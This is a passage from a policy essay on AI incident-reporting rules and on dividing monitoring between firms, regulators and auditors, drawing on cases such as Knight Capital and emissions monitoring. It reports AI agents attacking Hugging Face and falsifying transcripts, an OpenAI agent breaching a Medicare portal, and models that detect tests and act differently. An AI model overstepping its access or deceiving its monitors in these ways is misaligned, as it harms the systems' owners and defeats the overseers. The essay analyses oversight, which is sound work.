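An agency can do much of its monitoring without reading conversations. The provider could run the classifier and send the agency daily counts by topic and model version, leaving out any group with few conversations. The agency could then feed planted cases through the same classifier, without telling the provider which they were, and calculate for itself how often the classifier misses them. The agency would still depend on the provider to count honestly, so it would occasionally need to read a small random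 sample of conversations, under legal limits on how long it could keep them and what it could use them for.

The privacy objection is much weaker for agents that a firm runs internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and their messages to one another contained no customer questions. A regulator could read records like those, or receive within minutes the alerts they trigger, without learning anything about the public. It would still need to protect the trade secrets in them, as drug and bank regulators already do.

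## When a firm's alert must reach the authorities

Suppose the benefits office's agent wrongly stops payments to 300 claimants. The program alerts the duty manager, who suspends the agent within the hour. Someone then has to decide whether to tell a regulator. That decision depends on a second threshold, the point at which a firm or agency must report a problem to the authorities. This reporting threshold can fail even when the program's threshold works.

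If the program detects 90% of serious faults and staff report half of those, the authorities learn of 45% of all serious faults. Raising detection to 99% increases that share only to about 50%. If detection stays at 90% but staff report 90% of the detected faults, the share rises to 81%. An office whose managers are reluctant to report faults would therefore gain little from a better classifier.

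### Triggers and deadlines

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, such as a death (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

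Under the Commission's draft guidance, the incident or malfunction in the first part of the definition can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or a period of downtime, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A drift alarm at the benefits office might therefore qualify, but the provider would have to report it only if one of the listed harms followed. For the 300 claimants, whether such a harm followed would probably depend on whether stopping their payments breached EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

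The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Once the provider reports, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The reporting duty in Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, has formally applied since August 2, 2026, even though the Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems.

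The code of practice for general-purpose models covers those with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists the code's reporting deadlines, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists four kinds:

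- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the bill tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

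| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | August 2, 2026 on paper; high-risk rules from December 2, 2027 |
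| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | The Commission's AI Office | Model duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | January 1, 2026 |
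| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The state, through the new office | January 1, 2027 |

Most of these triggers require actual harm, so a firm often doesn't have to report a near miss. The deception clause in California's SB 53 is an exception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 would probably cover it only if the agents' falsified transcripts amounted to deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, which is arguable.

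Firms may also report more than they must. Hennis (2026), writing for a training company in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says OpenAI sent a report that the AI Act may not have required. If that is right, OpenAI chose caution, but a firm that preferred not to report could have read the same law as not requiring it.

These rules are harder to apply to harm that builds up across several systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without any agreement between the sellers. No algorithm had to malfunction for this to happen, so each provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing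 to report.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got the Medicare server to carry out instructions it sent through a public page. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

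The breach happened on June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, but did not email Services Australia until September 10.

The email came 84 days after the breach, with 55 of those days before August 12 and 29 after it. A 15-day deadline starting on August 12 would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four. Neither would have shortened the first 55 days, because such deadlines start only once the firm knows of the incident. A firm that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report later than a careful one without breaking the rule. A regulator could partly correct this by treating a long delay in detection as a failure in itself.

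Telling the authorities does not guarantee that the public will hear soon. OpenAI emailed its report to an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not notice it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on September 19. By then, the head of information security at Services Australia had told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

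Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later in September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The firm may be the only party that knows about a breach, which is a reason to make reporting easy as well as compulsory.

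OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that the company monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours. One quick report is encouraging, but this is the company's own account.

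The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for old incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

None of the four rules in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under those rules, firms report to authorities in Europe, California and New York, but the portal's owner was in Australia. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

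### Reports that can start incomplete

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, proposes a reporting template that would remove Kwon's reason for waiting. A firm would send a first report with what it could reasonably know, such as the system involved, the kind of harm and the suspected causes. It would mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body would give the incident an identification number, which the firm would use in follow-up and final reports.

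The template asks for the date an incident began and the date someone detected it. A regulator could use these to calculate how long each incident went undetected and see which firms were slow to notice their own failures. For the Medicare portal, the first report could have gone out in August with the start date filled in and the effect on patients marked "unknown".

The paper leaves open whether firms should also have to report near misses and minor incidents. More reports would help reveal harms that look trivial one at a time, much as pooling complaints from many benefits offices would. But they would also create more work for the people who write and read them, and a regulator with too many minor reports could overlook an urgent one. Requiring short, machine-readable reports for near misses and full ones for serious harm seems a sensible compromise.

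A reporting duty also depends on someone inside the firm acting on it. Of the 11 AI developers' published safety frameworks examined in the paper, only four explicitly describe channels for escalation and whistleblowing. Firms may have unpublished internal procedures, but an employee who disagrees with a decision not to report needs to know where to take the objection.

### Tumbler Ridge

The rules above concern harm done by AI systems and don't specify what a firm should do when its program detects that a user may be dangerous.

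In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. An automated review had flagged messages that referred to gun violence, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police and decided against it. The company's standard for alerting police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*).

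On February 10, 2026, the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded 25 others before killing herself, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

The program raised an alert and staff read it, so the first threshold worked. The reporting threshold did not lead to a warning, and the ban was a weak intervention because the shooter had a second account. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* quotes Marc Miller, a federal minister, calling the case "fundamentally a human error". That may be unfair to the employees. If the messages gave no sign of when an attack might happen, staff could have applied the standard correctly and still not called the police, in which case the fault would lie in the standard.

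After meeting ministers in March, OpenAI promised to set up a direct point of contact with the RCMP, refer people in distress to local services, and report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders. In April, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's safety protocols. At the end of that month, he said that the institute and OpenAI were still working out what the institute would receive, and that the government wanted to see the company's information before regulating. The government had not decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots.

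British Columbia has been more confrontational. The province hired law firms in Canada and California to explore legal action, according to Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. In September, its attorney general said she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI was contesting that order in October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

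### A lower threshold for telling the police

Requiring firms to report users sooner would also mean reporting many more harmless people, because when a harm is rare, most alerts about it are false. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in a country, and ten of them will write about violence and then carry out a serious attack within a year. Under a strict standard, the firm reports three of the ten, along with 100 people who would never have hurt anyone. Under a looser standard, it reports nine of the ten, but also 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. The looser standard therefore adds 1,650 innocent users for each additional attacker reported. If each report takes the police four hours, they need about 25 full-time officers to handle the reports made under the looser standard.

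These invented figures don't settle the argument against a lower threshold. If the police can prevent one in three of the attacks reported to them, the lower threshold prevents two more attacks a year. Many people would accept 9,900 mistaken reports for that if each led to a brief, polite visit, but far fewer would if the reports led to armed officers at the door or a permanent police file.

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that reporting too readily could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that firms should instead be more open about their standards and procedures. Publishing data would also let legislators use real figures instead of invented ones. Firms could disclose how many accounts they ban for violence and how many they report, and the police could disclose how many of those reports led to further action.

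A lower threshold may also discourage people from seeking help. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry professor at McGill University, told Global News that growing numbers of people use AI products for mental health support. Suppose 50,000 users a year confide violent thoughts that frighten them, and the chatbot persuades 5% of them, or 2,500 people, to see a professional. If fear of the police stops a fifth of the 50,000 from writing, 500 fewer people get that help. Some of those 500 may be more dangerous without it, so the policy could cause some of the violence it is meant to prevent. The size of this effect is uncertain.

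Canadian privacy law allows firms to disclose personal information to the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law. It does not require them to, so each firm sets its own threshold. If the law made disclosure compulsory and punished missed reports but not mistaken ones, a firm could best avoid punishment by reporting almost anyone who mentioned violence.

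Geist also sees little difference between requiring AI firms to monitor and report on chatbot conversations and requiring Google to do the same with emails. The comparison is fair on privacy, but an email has a recipient who can alert the authorities, while the provider may be the only other party that can see a chatbot conversation.

A narrower change would be to drop the word "imminent" and keep "credible" and "serious". Staff could then report a believable plan for an attack even if it had no date, without reporting everyone who writes angrily about a neighbour. Firms could also consult the police before identifying a user. OpenAI's staff, for example, could describe the messages to their contact at the RCMP and disclose the user's name only if the police judged the threat credible and the law allowed it. This would take longer than an automatic report, but there is usually time to consult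 when the danger isn't immediate.

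## Dividing the work between firms, agencies and independent monitors

The benefits office sets its own tolerance, runs its own program, reads its own alerts and decides for itself whether to suspend the assistant. These are separate functions, and different bodies can hold them:

- setting the tolerance
- running the instrument, which means computing the signal and comparing it with a threshold
- receiving the data, including the unwelcome results, in time to use them
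- ordering an intervention.

An office that holds all four functions can raise its tolerance whenever the alerts become embarrassing, and nobody outside will know. But giving a function to another body usually adds a delay. If the assistant's error rate rises to 3% and only a regulator may suspend it, claimants receive 6,000 materially wrong answers during a two-day wait for the order. A fast automatic stop therefore has to stay with whoever runs the instrument, but a body that takes months to decide can still set the tolerance. Automatic monitoring has long been used for both share trading and power-plant emissions, and the functions are divided differently in each.

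### Share trading

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US federal market regulator, adopted a rule requiring brokers to use software that rejects orders that look erroneous or would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker sets its own limits and must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

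The exchanges run another control, which since 2013 has generally kept a large company's shares from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes. The exchange doesn't have to work out whether anyone made a mistake or who did. The SEC approved the bands, so a broker can't widen them.

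The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates its member brokers, receives trading data and looks for misconduct. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how FINRA shares the work with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules for its members, subject to the SEC's approval, and can fine, suspend or expel members that break them. The SEC enforces the securities laws and its own rules. Both mostly act after the event, so a broker or an exchange has to make almost any intervention fast enough to prevent a loss.

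### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling, and made over 4 million trades from 212 small orders.

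From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty router and described an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them from memory. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

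Knight's staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The benefits office could make a similar mistake if it rolled back its assistant before it knew which version contained the fault.

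The missing control could have been simple. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which a short program could have done without analyzing the market.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, according to *Knight Capital Americas LLC* in NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database. The SEC concluded that the firm's controls had been inadequate for at least a year before the loss. Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself failed. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied. An AI firm could pass the same kind of review if its auditor tested every existing monitor but never looked for unmonitored activity.

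The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A broker's limit applies to a quantity that software can add up exactly, whereas the benefits office has to estimate how many answers are wrong. An exchange can also halt trading when a broker's own controls fail, because every broker's trades pass through it, but AI systems and their users have no equivalent body between them. A cloud provider could cut off a customer, but it usually can't tell a harmful answer from a good one.

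The incentives also differ. Knight bore most of the cost of its own failure, and the $12 million settlement was less than 3% of its trading loss. When the benefits assistant fails, claimants bear most of the loss. A rule that lets each firm choose its own limit is therefore riskier for AI than for trading.

### Power-plant emissions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives power plants less freedom. Under Part 75 of its air rules, which it wrote for a programme against acid rain, a plant's owner buys and operates its chimney monitors, but the agency controls almost everything about how they work. The plant must regularly test each monitor with gas of a known concentration. If the reading is too far off, the monitor's data don't count until the plant fixes the problem. The plant records emissions every hour and sends the records to the agency every quarter in a set electronic format.

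If data are missing, the plant must fill the gap using a formula that gives higher values as the monitor becomes less reliable, rather than assume that emissions were normal. Once a sulphur dioxide monitor has been available less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the highest concentration its chimney could produce. It must hold a permit for every ton it reports, so a broken monitor costs it money.

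The law sets the tolerance, the firm runs the instrument, and the government receives the data. The firm decides how to reduce its emissions, and the government can penalise it for exceeding its permits.

The missing-data rule would work well for AI. Suppose the benefits office had to count every answer missing from its log as materially wrong. With a true error rate of 0.6% and 2% of answers missing, it would report an error rate of about 2.6%, well above its tolerance. Managers would have a strong reason to keep the logging software running. A similar rule for AI laboratories could treat each unmonitored agent session as a suspected breach. OpenAI would have had to report tens of thousands of suspected breaches in July 2026, before anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

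Calibration transfers less well from emissions monitoring to AI. A bottle of reference gas contains the same substance that comes up the chimney, so a monitor that measures one correctly will probably measure the other correctly. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of planted cases, which may represent real errors much less well. A model may also detect a test and behave differently.

Emissions are also easier to add up than an AI's wrong answers. Every ton of sulphur dioxide counts the same, but a wrong answer might cost one claimant $5 and cause another to lose her home. A regulator also may not know how many agents a laboratory is running or where, whereas an inspector can count a plant's chimneys.

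### Access and skill

One argument for letting firms monitor themselves is that, as Hadfield points out, most of the knowledge about how advanced models work is inside the companies that build them. An outsider who sends test questions to a chatbot can see how it answers them, but can't tell how often real users ask such questions, whether a filter changed the answer, or whether the provider altered the model the next day. By contrast, a regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart.

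This is a strong argument for letting the firm run the instrument, but not for giving it the other functions. An engineer at the firm may know best how to detect a leak of personal data, but has no special knowledge of how many leaks the public should accept. The Knight case also shows that a firm can have full access to its own systems and still ignore their reports.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries, including high-risk ones. They concluded that how checks should be divided between public and private bodies depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a firm's claims. On all three grounds, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to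 a model's internal workings. They think private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient at reviewing a firm's governance and security, and at running tests that need only the model's answers.

They also estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The comparison is useful for planning, but case studies of what other industries do can't establish that those arrangements work best, or that they would suit a technology whose providers release new versions every few weeks.

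### Conflicts of interest

A firm that judges its own system has a conflict of interest. Hiring an outside auditor reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the auditor wants the firm to hire it again.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution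 readings, but auditors paid by the AI firms they audit have the same incentive to please their clients.

Public bodies also have conflicts of interest. Hadfield lists campaign donations, staff moving between government and industry, and regulators' dependence on firms for information. Any arrangement therefore risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A private auditor has a direct financial reason to be lenient, while a public one may be lenient because its minister wants investment or its staff hope to work for the firm later.

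### Cost and secrecy

If government does the monitoring, taxpayers bear the cost and the budget depends on politics. If firms pay private monitors, the cost rises with the size of the industry, but government still has to supervise the monitors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running even a register of auditors at $5 million to $10 million a year, based on an early version of the state's bill. To cover that, 50 registered auditors would each have to pay at least $100,000 a year, which could exclude the small specialist firms that the state presumably wants.

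Public monitoring isn't necessarily more open than private monitoring. In June 2026, an executive order led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier systems. Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. Hadfield's proposal for a national register of frontier models would also share firms' disclosures only with the government. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders need to know at least what the reviewers check and what result would count as a failure. Publishing this information would not normally reveal how to defeat the monitor.

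A mixed arrangement can give each body the tasks where its weaknesses matter least. For the benefits office, legislators could set the 1% tolerance so that the office couldn't quietly change it. The office could run the program and suspend the assistant without waiting for permission if there was a fault. An outside body that the office neither chose nor paid could plant test cases and receive the daily counts, and a regulator could order a longer suspension if the office ignored the results.

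### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a more ambitious mix of public and private regulation. Government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It would license several private regulators, and every firm in the industry would have to hire one. Each regulator would turn the outcomes into technical requirements, check whether its clients met them, and penalise those that didn't. Government would measure the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fell short.

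Government sets the tolerance, while the private regulator runs the instrument, receives the data and orders interventions. Some of the proposed instruments would monitor continuously. A regulator of driverless cars might require access to the vehicles' data and use machine learning to detect behaviour that made accidents more likely. It might also have the power to modify the cars' algorithms. A regulator of banks could automatically sample their transactions.

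Hadfield and Clark want competition because they think the necessary tools don't exist yet. A private regulator that invents a cheaper way to detect dangerous driving can win clients from its rivals, whereas a public agency has less reason to invest in one. Under their model, one private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, so a firm could satisfy several governments with a single set of checks.

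FINRA is only a partial precedent because it has no competitors and the SEC approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes. Hadfield notes that some scholars think FINRA has become so much like a government agency that it has lost the advantages of a private regulator.

### The most lenient regulator

The obvious objection is that firms will choose whichever regulator asks least of them. Regulators that want clients will then compete to be lenient.

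Hadfield replies that private regulators can compete on cost and convenience but not on results. A regulator that lets its clients miss the outcomes set by government loses its licence and all its market share. Having several regulators makes this threat credible, because government can close one without leaving the industry unsupervised. Rivals also have a reason to report a competitor that cheats, and government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand firms. Hadfield concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators and may be less likely. However, the argument is based on incentives and has no measurements to support it.

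The threat of losing its licence deters a private regulator from being lenient only if government is likely enough to notice. Suppose the regulator can earn an extra $2 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million. Leniency then pays unless the chance of losing the licence is more than 10% a year.

Government can easily detect a lenient regulator when the errors are common. Suppose the required outcome is an error rate of at most 1%, and the lenient regulator's clients have a rate of 2%. If government checks 1,000 random answers and investigates when it finds 16 or more errors, it will catch the lenient regulator about 84% of the time. About 5% of the time, it will wrongly investigate a regulator whose clients are exactly at 1%.

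Government can't identify a lenient private regulator by counting failures when the failures are rare disasters. Suppose government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a developer's model causes a catastrophe, and a lenient regulator lets each of its five clients run at 1 in 100. There is a 95% chance that none of the five causes a catastrophe in a given year, and about a 61% chance that none does in ten years, so the regulator would probably keep a perfect record for a long time. Hadfield suggests, as one possible required outcome, that a model should not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a biological weapon above the risk from existing methods. To check that, government would have to judge the private regulator's tests, which takes much of the technical skill that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary for government.

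Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several of these difficulties. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, as is roughly the case at the frontier, they may not provide enough business for competing regulators. They also discuss two failures of oversight through intermediaries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, they argue, the US aviation regulator's supervision was badly underfunded. They conclude that government has to pay for proper oversight, but a government that won't fund direct regulation may not fund the supervision of private regulators either.

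Hadfield and Clark disclosed that, when they published the proposal, Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI and Clark was a founder of Anthropic. AI companies would be the customers in the market they describe, though these ties don't make their argument wrong.

### What exists by December 2026

No government has created a regulatory market for AI. American states and companies have adopted several less ambitious measures, but none gives an outsider the power to order an intervention.

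| Measure | Function that moves | Continuous or periodic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Receiving the data, partly, to an auditor and the state | Periodic audit, once a year | Compulsory for the largest developers from January 1, 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | None by requirement; a firm may let an approved body assess its system | Neither required | Voluntary; the state has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria |
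| California, AB 1405 | None; it regulates the people who carry out audits | Periodic audit | Compulsory registration from January 1, 2029 |
| White House accord | Receiving the data, partly, to an outside auditor | Periodic audit | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Receiving the data, to outsiders inside the firm | Potentially continuous | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |

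### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York, the other states with laws on frontier developers, don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

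According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it published with redactions. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest.

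But the audit doesn't change the tolerance. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which are safety plans that developers write for themselves. The auditor also recommends improvements. If a developer's framework said nothing about monitoring internal evaluations, the developer could probably leave them unmonitored, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and still pass the audit. An annual audit also can't stop an attack that lasts three days, though it can establish whether the firm's own monitors were running, and the prospect of a published report may persuade the firm to run them.

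### California's verification organisations

California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, creates a legal category of "independent verification organisation". The text on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) defines this as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so. The law sets no outcomes for these auditors to check AI firms against. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designation, so none of these organisations exists yet.

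The law doesn't require any firm to use a designated organisation, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". A designated organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the report doesn't have to include how the systems it assessed performed.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. Government would then have set some of the tolerances. Under another version, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, a court can consider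 an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive.

Dropping the presumption gives developers less reason to buy an assessment, but also less reason to look for a lenient assessor, because a certificate would no longer protect them much in court.

The rules on payment address only part of the conflict of interest. The assessed firm may pay the organisation at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. But the firm can choose its assessor and switch to another the next year, which gives assessors an incentive to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive. The agency could reduce the problem by rechecking a random sample of assessments, since it has to develop procedures for suspending organisations that fall below appropriate standards.

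AB 1405, a companion law signed the same day, covers auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a firm for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, which gives them more reason to please a firm that might later hire them.

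Neither law requires anyone to monitor a live system. They may matter more as preparation for later laws. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If legislators require audits, they will need qualified auditors, and California will have a way to identify them. However, Illinois's first compulsory audits could begin a year before California's register has to open.

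### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit.

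The companies keep control of the tolerance, the instrument and the power to intervene. A board committee may receive information that previously stopped with managers, which could help if employees had noticed a problem but nobody senior had listened. The auditor takes some of the data outside the firm, but the firm can replace an auditor it dislikes. The accord does cover companies that state laws might miss, such as Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. A company that broke its commitments would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, though a later president might not object.

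### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies could come closest to continuous outside monitoring. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An annual auditor sees the records that exist at the time of the audit. An evaluator with an employee's access could see an alert on the day it arrived, ask the on-call engineer about it, and notice that a category of work had no monitor. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have connected the agents' message board, which one team saw in May 2026, with the outage on July 5, if someone had told her about both.

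Evaluators who work inside a firm also find it harder to stay independent, because daily contact with the engineers may lead them to share the engineers' view of which risks are acceptable. Rotating evaluators between firms would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the systems, and the firms would worry about their secrets leaking.

The pledges also depend on the firms' continued goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, employs its own resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and can order a reactor to shut down. An evaluator at an AI laboratory who sees agents attacking another company can warn the staff, and perhaps the public if her contract allows it, but she can't stop the agents unless the laboratory has given her that power. The laboratory could let her pause a run for two hours, as the benefits office's program can do with housing answers,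 while someone senior decides what to do.
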